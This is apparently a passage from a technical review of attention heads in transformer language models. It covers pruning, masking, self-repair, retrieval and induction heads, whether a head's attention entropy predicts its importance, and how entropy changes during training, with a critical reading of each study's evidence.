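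All four models have a first-layer head that is relevant but unconfident and attends to rare words. Voita and colleagues tested this head in the subtitle model on sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most common. It gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, the head gave its largest weight to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of such cases.

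This head shows that a head can be important and selective without putting most of its weight on one word. Its low confidence doesn't necessarily mean high entropy, because the confidence measure leaves out the end-of-sentence token. A head that put 0.3 of its weight on the rarest word and 0.7 on the end-of-sentence token would have a confidence of 0.3 but an entropy of only 0.61 nats.

### Pruning with gates

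To test whether the other heads matter, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number that is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but that number changes in whole steps and so gives training no gradient to follow. They solved this problem by making the gates random:

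1. They started from a fully trained model and gave each head a gate with its own probability distribution between 0 and 1. The distribution can produce values of exactly 0 and exactly 1.
2. For each batch of training sentences, they drew a new value for every gate.
3. They added a penalty to the translation loss, proportional to the sum of the probabilities that each gate is not 0. This sum changes smoothly, so training can reduce it.
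4. They continued training the network and the gate distributions together. Almost every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed, so they could then treat the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

A larger penalty leaves fewer heads. When only the encoder was pruned, the decoder's parameters were kept fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads.

On WMT English-Russian, the encoder needed 10 of its 48 heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full model scored about 30. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

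With 17 encoder heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every role the researchers had identified. These included the rare-word role, so a head didn't need high confidence to survive. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads. For example, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Survival therefore shows that the roles are useful, but the surviving heads may no longer do exactly what they did before pruning.

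Voita and colleagues also pruned the whole model, including the decoder's own attention and its cross-attention to the encoder. The WMT model lost no accuracy with 75 of its 144 heads left, and fell from 29.6 to 28.90 BLEU with 26 left. A model with the same 26 heads trained from scratch scored 28.41. The extra heads may therefore help a model learn useful roles during training, even if it can do without those heads later.

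### Removing heads without further training

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) masked heads in trained models, using BERT and a larger English-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. They did not train the models further after masking, so the remaining heads could not learn new roles.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first masked each of a translation model's 96 encoder heads on its own. Only 8 changed the BLEU score significantly, and for 4 of these the score went up. The most harmful removal lowered BLEU by 0.53, from 36.05. The effects of masking each head were correlated across two test sets, with a coefficient above 0.5, so the important heads are partly the same across types of text.

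Next, they kept only the best head in one layer and left all the other layers intact. Most layers worked almost as well with one head, but the last layer of cross-attention did not. Keeping only its best head lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU, or by 18.89 when they chose the head on one test set and measured the effect on another. The decoder depends on cross-attention for information about the source sentence, so this layer may need several heads to collect different parts of it. Cross-attention heads also tended to survive pruning longest in Voita and colleagues' models.

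Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those whose masks had the smallest effect on the loss according to its gradient. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm on the main tests, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. On an easier task, judging whether a film review is positive, they could remove up to 60% of BERT's heads, so the number of removable heads depends on the test.

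"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also repeated the pruning during the training of a smaller translation model. In the first two epochs, or passes through the training data, most heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, removing up to 40% of the heads left 85% to 90% of the original BLEU score. The division between important and unimportant heads therefore develops during training.

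### Why removable heads may still matter

Masking heads one at a time can't detect a role that two heads share. If two heads both identify the subject of a verb, masking either one may change nothing, while masking both removes the information. This is consistent with Michel and colleagues' results, where most heads could be removed individually without harm, but removing more than 20% to 40% of the heads together harmed performance.

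Other parts of a model can also compensate for a missing head, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer can increase its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the size of this compensation. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

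In GPT-2 small, self-repair changes what the remaining heads attend to after others are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Name mover heads attend to this name and copy it to the output. When researchers remove the name movers in layer 9, some later heads, called backup heads, attend to the name more and raise its score. Other later heads, which normally attend to the name and lower its score, attend to it less. Two heads of this second kind account for 39% of the self-repair.

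*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that such heads respond to damage. It finds that some later heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, so removing the name movers leaves them nothing to counteract. On either account, the drop in performance after a head is removed can understate its contribution.

A head can also look redundant because the test doesn't cover what it does. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained a gate for each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, with all other parameters fixed. Removing 729 heads improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16, but the number of training passages the model could continue word for word from their first 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473.

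This doesn't show that the removed heads specialise in memorised text, because removing 729 heads at random reduced the number even further, to 330, although it also raised perplexity to 146.82. Training the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed a different set of heads, so a head is redundant only for a particular task.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that, on memorised text, average entropy per head rose from 1.27 before pruning to 3.53 afterwards. The removal of low-entropy heads could explain this rise. They argue that it can't, because entropy played no part in choosing the heads, but the gates could have kept high-entropy heads for some other reason.

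The entropy totals show that the surviving heads became broader on average. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,200 heads added up to 1,527.66. Entropy is never negative, so the 471 survivors averaged at most 1,527.66 / 471, or 3.24, before pruning. They averaged 3.53 afterwards, so their average entropy rose by at least 0.29. The same calculation for Pythia-2.8B, where 628 of 1,024 heads survived, gives a rise of at least 0.25. Entropy measured in a pruned model therefore doesn't describe how the same heads behaved in the intact model.

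Some removable heads probably contribute little, such as the heads with strong sinks that Sok and colleagues removed. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates heads that are irrelevant to a task from those that harm performance. It fits a gate to each head twice, once with pressure towards open gates and once with pressure towards closed gates. A gate that stays open both times marks a useful head, one that stays closed marks a harmful head, and one that follows the pressure marks an irrelevant head.

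### Induction heads and function vector heads

Larger language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. Many researchers attributed this ability, called in-context learning, to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. Another explanation involves function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task.

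Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and measured how much weight each head put on the token that followed the current one in the first copy. To score function vector heads, they took each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this helped the model predict the right answer.

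An induction score near 1 implies sharp attention, because it requires almost all the weight to be on one token. This fits the low entropy that Vig and Belinkov measured for an induction head in GPT-2 small, although they used ordinary sentences. The function vector score depends only on a head's output, so a high-scoring head could have any entropy.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with their averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, but mainly because some of them were also function vector heads. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about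 as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads remained harmful even with the top induction heads spared.

The result depends on how in-context learning is defined. Some earlier studies measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so a head's role can change while the model learns.

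### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from distant parts of a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for them by hiding a short sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies. A token counts as copied if the head gives it the largest attention weight when the model outputs the same token.

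In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage.

Removing only some retrieval heads also shows how they share work. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, twelve heads were active for every needle, while weaker heads copied only some tokens or worked only in some contexts. With only the strongest heads masked, the weaker ones still recovered part of the needle. For a needle that recommended eating a sandwich in a particular park, the model might mention the sandwich but omit the park.

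The damage depended strongly on the task. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads hurt performance on questions about recent news articles and on problems that the model solved by writing out its reasoning. Masking them made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. Most retrieval heads could therefore appear redundant in a test limited to short factual questions.

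The retrieval score doesn't measure entropy, and low entropy wouldn't show that retrieval had succeeded, because a head that moves nearly all its weight from the needle to a sink still has low entropy. When a model hallucinated an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token instead of the needle.

Three papers from 2026 make practical use of retrieval heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* keeps all keys and values for retrieval heads and discards distant tokens for the others. *From Interpretability to Performance* masks retrieval heads to generate worse answers, then trains the intact model to prefer its original answers over these. The method helps most in models where a few heads do most of the retrieval. *DySCO* selects heads by how much weight they put on relevant passages in realistic tasks, a criterion that doesn't require the model to copy the text word for word.

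### How many heads a model needs

A simplified model by Sagitova and colleagues suggests why trained transformers have spare heads. Its heads look for one relevant token among noise, and that token is marked by a few hidden features, which are fixed directions in the token vectors. The researchers trained a single attention layer, then removed heads one by one, rescaling the remaining output to keep the total weight constant. With 8 heads and 4 features, they could remove about 4 heads before the error rose substantially. In general, the model needed about one head per hidden feature.

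With ordinary softmax, heads in the same model tend to learn mixtures of features rather than one feature each, so several heads can carry overlapping information. Replacing softmax with functions that let heads switch off produced more specialised heads, and removing too many of these heads did more damage than with ordinary softmax. The model has only one layer and no feed-forward network, so we can't use the rule of one head per feature to predict how many heads a language model needs.

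If heads overlap, a pruning method should keep heads that complement each other rather than those with the highest individual scores. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) groups BERT's heads by how their attention patterns differ between classes of input, such as positive and negative reviews. From each group, it keeps the head whose mask affects the loss most, then trains the pruned model for three more epochs.

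The table compares this method with the strongest existing one, which learns the weights and the choice of heads together. The tasks are rating the sentiment of a review on a five-point scale and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model and task | Heads kept | Full model | Complementary heads | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, sentiment | 18.1% | 53.6 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
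| BERT-large, sentiment | 15.3% | 56.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| BERT-base, inference | 19.4% | 84.2 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| BERT-large, inference | 14.8% | 86.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

Two other methods did far worse, with accuracies as low as 31.0% for BERT-large on sentiment, but their pruned models received no further training. The difference could therefore come from choosing complementary heads, from retraining, or from both. A better control would keep random heads and apply the same three epochs of training.

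The two methods in the table also kept quite different heads. In one BERT-base run on sentiment, each kept 26 heads, but only 11 were the same. The complementary method favoured layers 7 to 9, while the other favoured layers 10 to 12. Different sets of heads can therefore support similar accuracy after retraining, so a head's survival under one pruning method is weak evidence that the model needs that head.

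## Does a head's entropy predict its importance?

A head's entropy alone does not reliably predict whether a trained model needs that head. Focused heads matter more in some experiments and broad heads in others, and most of these experiments compare heads that also differ in other ways, such as their depth in the model.

A head can be unimportant whether its entropy is low or high. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink token has low entropy, but removing it often does little harm. A head whose parameters are all zero has the highest possible entropy, because its scores are all equal, but it adds nothing to the model's output. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that setting 70% of a model's heads to zero raised mean entropy from 2.01 nats to 3.56 when the heads were chosen by the size of their weights, and to 3.54 when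 they were chosen at random. The mean attention weight on the first token fell from 0.42 to 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. A pruned model's attention can therefore look much broader on average just because the model contains heads that no longer do anything.

Entropy could still predict importance on average among working heads. Several studies have used entropy to choose which heads to remove, keep or transfer to another model.

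### Adding low entropy to a pruning score

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, give focused heads extra protection from pruning. Their head importance-entropy score is

HIES = αI + (1 − α)(1 − E)

where I is a head's gradient importance and E is its attention entropy. Gradient importance, which Michel and colleagues also used, is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the size of the head's output, averaged over inputs. Choi and colleagues rescale both quantities so that the lowest value in the model becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. E is therefore not the same as normalised entropy. They prune the heads with the lowest scores first.

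Changing the mixing weight α can reverse the order in which two heads are pruned. Suppose a focused head has importance I = 0.2 and entropy E = 0.1, and a broad head has I = 0.5 and E = 0.9. At α = 0.5, the focused head scores 0.55 and the broad head 0.30, so the broad head is pruned first. At α = 0.9, the focused head scores 0.27 and the broad head 0.46, so the focused head is pruned first.

The idea came from Choi and colleagues' attempt to prune BERT by gradient importance alone, in which accuracy held up at first and then dropped sharply. In a film review that the pruned model misclassified, they found that some of the removed heads had attended strongly to the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion, while some of the remaining heads attended mostly to uninformative words. This suggests a reason for the drop in accuracy, but one review isn't enough to establish it.

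The main test uses BERT-base on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases. The table shows the average score, which was 86.80 before pruning.

| Heads pruned | Random | Entropy only | Gradient importance | HIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

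With half the heads removed, pruning by gradient importance beat random pruning by 9.7 points, and adding entropy gained only another 1.9. More than half of that 1.9 came from a single task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score rose from 59.48 to 68.52. This relative increase is the 15.2% improvement that the paper headlines. On three of the other seven tasks, adding entropy raised the score by less than 0.1 points or lowered it slightly.

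HIES also helped in larger models. LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks was up to 10.54% higher, in relative terms, with HIES than with gradient importance. For the image classifier ViT-Large, accuracy with 20% of the heads removed was 49.82% higher. Adding entropy to a different score, based on the size of each head's output, also reduced the losses from heavy pruning in LLaMA-2-7B. This is fairly good evidence that the entropy term helps, at least when many heads are removed.

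It is harder to tell whether low entropy itself helps. The entropy-only results would be the most direct evidence, but the order of removal is unclear. Choi and colleagues describe this method as removing the most focused heads first, and it did worse than random pruning at 30% and 50%, as expected if focused heads matter. But they name the method after the attention deficit, which is one minus the entropy. If they ranked heads by that deficit and removed the lowest first, as they do with their other scores, they would have removed the broadest heads first, and the result would mean the opposite. Their appendix also prints the HIES formula with E in place of 1 − E, although the text beside it still describes keeping focused heads. Clearly labelled results for both orders of removal would resolve the ambiguity.

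Tuning also favours HIES. According to the main text, Choi and colleagues search for the best α for each task and pruning level, although the appendix describes one fixed value. Their score maps support the main text. On one task, most first-layer heads have a gradient importance near 0 but a combined score above 0.5, while on another the two scores are almost identical. HIES is practically the same as gradient importance when α is close to 1, so a tuned HIES should rarely do much worse, even if entropy is useless for a task.

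Another possible explanation for the gain is how the removed heads are distributed across layers. Pruning by gradient importance mostly removes heads from BERT's lower layers, while HIES spreads the removals across the network. Removing nearly all the heads from a few layers may do more damage than removing some from every layer, regardless of which heads are chosen. To separate the two effects, researchers could prune by gradient importance but take the same number of heads from each layer as HIES does.

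Choi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap between a pruned model's error on new data and its error on its training data. This limit rises more when focused heads are removed, but a higher limit doesn't mean a larger gap. They also prove that gradient importance and entropy carry complementary information, but the proof assumes that two closely related quantities are uncorrelated, which is most of what they set out to show. They checked this assumption on BERT and LLaMA-2-7B.

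*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (2025) suggests that heads with low "l1 entropy" could be removed to save computation. This entropy is computed from a head's attention expressed in a special mathematical basis, not from the attention weights of one query, so the suggestion does not directly bear on whether focused heads matter.

### Keeping only the most focused heads

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, used entropy alone to choose which attention heads to keep in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. In these hybrid models, most layers carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, and only some use attention. In each attention layer, the researchers kept the k heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. They then asked the models to find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated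 text.

Jamba's retrieval stayed nearly perfect with only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%. Its MMLU score fell by 6 points, compared with about 42 points with no attention. A small set of focused heads can therefore provide much of the benefit of attention in this model.

But Michalak and Abreu report no comparison with five random heads or the five broadest ones, so these results don't show that low entropy is a good way to choose heads. On GLUE, the version with five focused heads scored 9.1 points below the full model, which was worse than the version with no attention, at 6.6 points below. The researchers take this as a sign that their selection rule is not the best one. Sinks could be part of the problem, because a rule based only on low entropy will also select heads that attend to a sink.

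The smallest model, RecurrentGemma-2B, provides some evidence that broad heads matter. When the researchers applied the rule only while the model was writing its answer, retrieval remained stable until one head per layer was left. When they also applied it while the model was reading the prompt, even light pruning cut accuracy to about 20%. Light pruning removes only the broadest heads, so the model seems to need some of them to read the prompt. Michalak and Abreu instead stress that errors made during reading persist, because the model stores each token's keys and values and reuses them for every later token. Both explanations can hold, since removing a head causes such errors only if the head was contributing something.

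This study's rule selects heads by their entropy while the model is running, not by their average entropy. It can therefore keep a head whose attention is usually broad but becomes focused when it finds the hidden sentence. Low entropy at that moment could be informative even if average entropy isn't.

### Transferring focused heads to a new task

The clearest result in favour of focused heads comes from a training experiment in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026). Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained small transformers, most with two layers of four heads, first on sequences generated by simple algorithms and then on the target task.

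In one case, the first stage used a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. The model read a series of additions and removals and had to predict the final contents. In the second stage, it read 30 pairs of markers and values, followed by one of the markers, and had to give the matching value. Models averaged 11.3% accuracy without the first stage and 55.2% with it, though accuracy with it varied widely between runs. When Jiang and colleagues transferred only the attention parameters and started the rest of the network from random values, accuracy rose to 98.9%. Transferring only the feed-forward networks gave 7.1%. The useful part of what the models learned from the stack task was therefore in the attention heads.

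After the second stage, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 nats, or 2.2 effective tokens. The other three had about 3.0 nats, or 20 effective tokens. Jiang and colleagues then went back to the models from the first stage and transferred only three heads:

- The three heads that ended up with the lowest entropy did as well as all eight, and in some cases better.
- The three that ended up with the highest entropy did about as well as no pretrained attention.

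These results are averages over ten runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues tried to make heads focused without pretraining by adding a penalty to the training loss that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8 nats. Accuracy on the marker task was far lower than with the pretrained heads.

The failure makes sense because the penalty rewards a head for concentrating its weight on any token, right or wrong. To answer correctly, the model has to find the earlier copy of the marker and retrieve the value beside it. A head that always attends to the first token keeps the penalty just as low as one that helps with this task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that low entropy is a side effect of what the heads learned, and their experiment supports this well.

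The transfer result is also limited as evidence that entropy predicts importance. Jiang and colleagues identified the low-entropy heads only after the second stage, when the heads had adapted to the new task. Heads that learn to find one value among 30 pairs will become focused, so choosing low-entropy heads may partly have meant choosing the heads that had learned the task. A real prediction would use entropy measured at the end of the first stage. The researchers also don't report which layers the chosen heads were in. With only two layers, three broad heads could all be in the same one, which would make the comparison partly one between layers.

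### Masking the broadest heads in Qwen3

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest result for broad heads. In Qwen3-0.6B, they masked the four heads that had stayed broad on all eleven benchmarks, and separately the three that had stayed focused. For comparison, they masked four sets of other heads, which they describe as random. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

| Heads masked | Layers | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | NarrativeQA | Needle test |
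|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 | 32 | 50.5 | 13.7 | 81 |
| Four broad | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 11.0 | 69 |
| Three focused | 4, 25, 28 | 25 | 29 | 46 | 14.2 | 80 |
| Random set 1 | 4, 4, 4, 21 | 20 | 37 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 83 |
| Random set 2 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 24 | 32 | 47 | 12.2 | 72 |
| Random set 3 | 1, 4, 21 | 25 | 32 | 46 | 12.6 | 74 |
| Random set 4 | 2, 10, 23 | 23 | 27 | 50.5 | 14.5 | 84 |

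Masking the broad heads reduced the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32 to 7, and the score on MMLU from 50.5 to 18. Sampling error can't explain drops this large. If these runs used the samples of 100 problems that Chen and colleagues drew for their entropy measurements, a GSM8K score of 32 has a standard error of about 5 points. The 25-point drop on GSM8K is five times that, while masking the focused heads lowered the score by only 3 points, to 29, which is well within the error.

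At least some of these four heads are clearly important, but the experiment doesn't show that their breadth is the reason. Three of them are in layer 1, and every later layer builds on that layer's output, so removing several heads there could do unusual damage whatever their entropy.

The random sets don't rule this out. None of them removes three heads from layer 1, and only set 3 removes any. Set 1 also removes three heads from one layer and one from another, but it uses layers 4 and 21. Chen and colleagues could have masked three of the other 13 heads in layer 1. Testing a few dozen of the 286 possible combinations would show whether the broad heads are exceptional.

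Chen and colleagues state that they excluded the broad and focused heads from the random sets, but set 2 contains layer 2, head 6, one of the four broad heads. The GSM8K score stayed at 32 when this head and three others were masked. Masking this head is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which must depend on at least one of the three broad heads in layer 1, perhaps in combination with it.

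The focused heads are also a weak comparison because they are all in later layers than the broad heads. Some may also be nearly inactive, since they attend mostly to sinks. If Qwen3's sink, like GPT-2's, forms only after the first layer's attention, the layer 1 heads will have higher entropy and probably larger outputs than later heads only because they have no sink to attend to.

Removing heads by setting their output to zero could also exaggerate their importance. A very broad head averages over much of the text, so its output is almost the same for many queries. Later layers may rely on that nearly constant vector without using any information about specific tokens. Zeroing the output removes this constant part as well as the part that varies with the text. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs, as Yin and Steinhardt did, would remove only the part that varies.

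The drop on MMLU may reflect this kind of general disruption. A score of 18 is below the 25 that random guessing among four options would give, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. However, it still scored 69 out of 100 on the needle test, so it wasn't completely broken. Scores fell much less on that test and on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long texts, than on mathematics and MMLU. Chen and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that broad heads matter most for reasoning.

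They also attribute the conflict with HIES to its supporting evidence, which they say comes only from simple sentiment classification. But Choi and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K and ten MMLU subjects, where HIES improved on gradient importance by an average of 14.67%.

Both studies could be right. The four broad heads make up less than 1% of Qwen3-0.6B's 448 heads, while HIES ranks every head in a model. A few of the broadest heads could be essential even if focused heads are slightly more useful on average. HIES could also keep such a head if the head's gradient importance were high enough.

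### Comparing heads in the same layer

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues does control for depth. They trained transformers with 573 million parameters and let two heads in one layer run twice, so that the second pass could use the results of the first. In each layer they tested, they compared repeating the two broadest heads with repeating the two most focused ones. The table shows perplexity (lower is better), which was 23.973 without repetition.

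| Layer | Two broadest heads | Two most focused heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.452 | 23.502 | 23.503 |
| 8 | 23.487 | 23.505 | 23.537 |
| 16 | 23.503 | 23.797 | 23.711 |

Repeating the broadest heads helped most in all three layers. But in layers 2 and 8, repeating the focused heads gave 90% and 96% as much improvement, so most of the benefit there came from the repetition itself. The gap is clear only in layer 16, the last in the model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell whether differences of 0.05 or 0.02 are more than noise.

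The experiment also measures how much a model gains from extra computation in a head, not how much it would lose without the head. A head could be essential to the model even if a second pass through it adds nothing.

In these models, all the heads in layer 1 stayed close to the maximum entropy throughout training. Chen and colleagues excluded the layer from their method for choosing heads because its heads showed no sign of specialising. In Qwen3-0.6B, however, they interpret the broad heads in layer 1 as hubs that gather information for reasoning. Both interpretations could be correct because the models are different, but high entropy in layer 1 isn't enough to identify a head as a hub.

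### Sparser attention can leave more heads removable

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, found that small transformers that summarise news articles could have more heads pruned without much harm when their heads were more focused. If focused heads were generally more important, pruning them should have done more harm. The models are old, but few later studies change how focused the heads are and then prune them.

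One summarization study replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the amount so that the remaining weights sum to one. It turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax would leave a third of the weight on the last two tokens. With sparsemax, 97% of the encoder's attention weights became zero, and the quality of the summaries barely changed.

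Baan and colleagues then tested 64 heads, half in the encoder and half in the decoder's cross-attention, in two ways. First, they masked one head at a time. In the softmax model, masking made a significant difference for only one head, which had been trained specifically to copy words from the article. In the sparsemax model, it made a significant difference for nine heads. By this test, sharper attention made individual heads more important.

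Next, they pruned both models with the gates that Voita and colleagues had developed for translation, which let the remaining heads adapt. They could remove 34 of the 64 heads from the softmax model and 43 from the sparsemax model, which had sharper attention. In both cases, ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one, fell by less than 0.1 from about 39.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests of importance. Masking a head measures how much performance drops when the rest of the model stays fixed, while pruning with further training tests whether other heads can learn to take over. Masking a head can therefore hurt performance even if the model could learn to do without it. Any claim that entropy predicts importance has to specify how importance was measured.

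Heads that were free to spread their attention survived pruning more often in Baan and colleagues' model. They kept softmax in the top layer of the decoder because performance collapsed when the copying head used sparsemax. All eight softmax heads survived, compared with 13 of the 56 sparsemax heads. But all eight were in the same layer, so their position could explain their survival just as well. Most of the surviving sparsemax heads attended to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. One surviving encoder head attended almost exclusively to the word "the", which has no obvious value for a summary.

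### What a decisive test would control

A better test would measure entropy in an intact model, mask every head in turn on separate inputs, and check whether entropy predicts the damage. It would have to control for four other properties:

- **Layer.** Researchers should compare broad and focused heads within the same layer, and use random sets that take the same number of heads from each layer as the set they are testing.
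- **Sink weight.** They should compare heads with similar sink weights, or report entropy both with and without the sink. Otherwise the focused group will fill up with heads that attend mostly to a sink.
- **Output size.** A head with a very small output can't matter much, whatever its entropy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that output length relative to the layer average identified removable heads better than entropy did, so entropy has to add something to that measure to be useful.
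- **Task.** The test should cover retrieval, reasoning and ordinary text prediction, since the broad heads in Qwen3-0.6B mattered much more for mathematics than for finding a hidden sentence.

For Qwen3-0.6B, this would take 448 masking runs per task, which is feasible for such a small model. Researchers could use layer, sink weight and output size to predict the damage, then add entropy as a predictor. If this improves predictions for held-out heads, entropy contains information about importance that the other measures lack. They would also need to mask heads in groups to detect shared roles, and repeat the analysis in other models to see whether the effect has the same direction.

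## How entropy changes during training

A transformer begins training with its attention spread almost evenly. Its average attention entropy falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and the drop is much larger in some heads than in others. In training runs that fail, entropy often drops to nearly zero at about the time the loss becomes unstable. Developers of large models now limit attention scores to prevent such failures, but it is unclear whether low entropy causes them.

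### Near-equal weights at the start

Before training, the query and key matrices contain small random numbers, so the scores for any query are close together and softmax gives the tokens nearly equal weights. The table shows what happens as one token's score rises above the rest, for a query that can read 128 tokens. The first column gives the gap between that score and the other 127, which are all equal.

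| Gap | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 4.85 | 128 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.79 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.1 |

A score gap of 2 barely changes the entropy, while widening it from 4 to 8 removes most of the entropy. Scores can therefore grow for some time with little effect before entropy falls quickly.

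In a real model, the scores differ slightly from the start. If they are normally distributed with a small standard deviation σ, the entropy is roughly ln n − σ²/2. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) draw their initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. One of their experiments uses token vectors of 1,536 numbers, which gives the initial scores a standard deviation of about 1,536 × 0.02², or 0.61. Entropy therefore starts only about 0.19 nats below its maximum.

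If attention is so even that every query takes nearly the same average in layer after layer, the tokens' vectors can become almost identical, a failure known as rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) presents a theory of initialisation that covers both rank collapse and the opposite failure, entropy collapse.

Attention scores grow during training partly because queries and keys can lengthen each other. A score's gradient with respect to the query is proportional to the key, and its gradient with respect to the key is proportional to the query. *QUEST* (2026) describes the resulting feedback. When attending to a token reduces the loss, training lengthens that token's key. The longer key then produces larger updates to the queries that match it, and attention becomes sharper.

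### Falling entropy and diverging heads

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured attention entropy at checkpoints of OLMo 1B, an open language model trained for 738,000 steps. Entropy fell throughout training, sharply at first and more gradually afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tracked each of the 256 heads in their 573-million-parameter Llama-style model as it trained on 20 billion tokens. Entropy generally fell in this model too. Early in training, it fell in every layer, but the order of the layers from broadest to most focused changed little, so the differences between layers appeared early.

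Within each deep layer, the variance of entropy between heads rose rapidly and then declined. In shallow layers it rose slowly throughout training, except in layer 1, where every head's attention stayed broad and the variance remained near zero.

Chen and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how far heads have specialised, and conclude that a model matures from its deep layers to its shallow ones. The measurements support only the narrower claim that heads in deep layers begin to differ in entropy earlier in training than heads in shallow layers. A layer can contain many specialised heads and still show little variance in entropy, because heads with different roles can have the same entropy.

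The later decline in deep layers could also be an effect of the scale. Chen and colleagues use normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1, so if its mean across heads is m, its variance can't exceed m(1 − m). That limit is 0.25 for a mean of 0.5 but only 0.09 for a mean of 0.1. As a layer's mean entropy falls, the variance may have to shrink even if the heads' roles don't change.

Attention sinks could also explain the early rise in variance. If a few heads in each deep layer start attending to the first token early in training, their entropy drops and the variance jumps. Layer 1 would not show this rise if the sink forms only in later layers, as it does in GPT-2. Measuring the attention weight on the first token at the same checkpoints would test this explanation.

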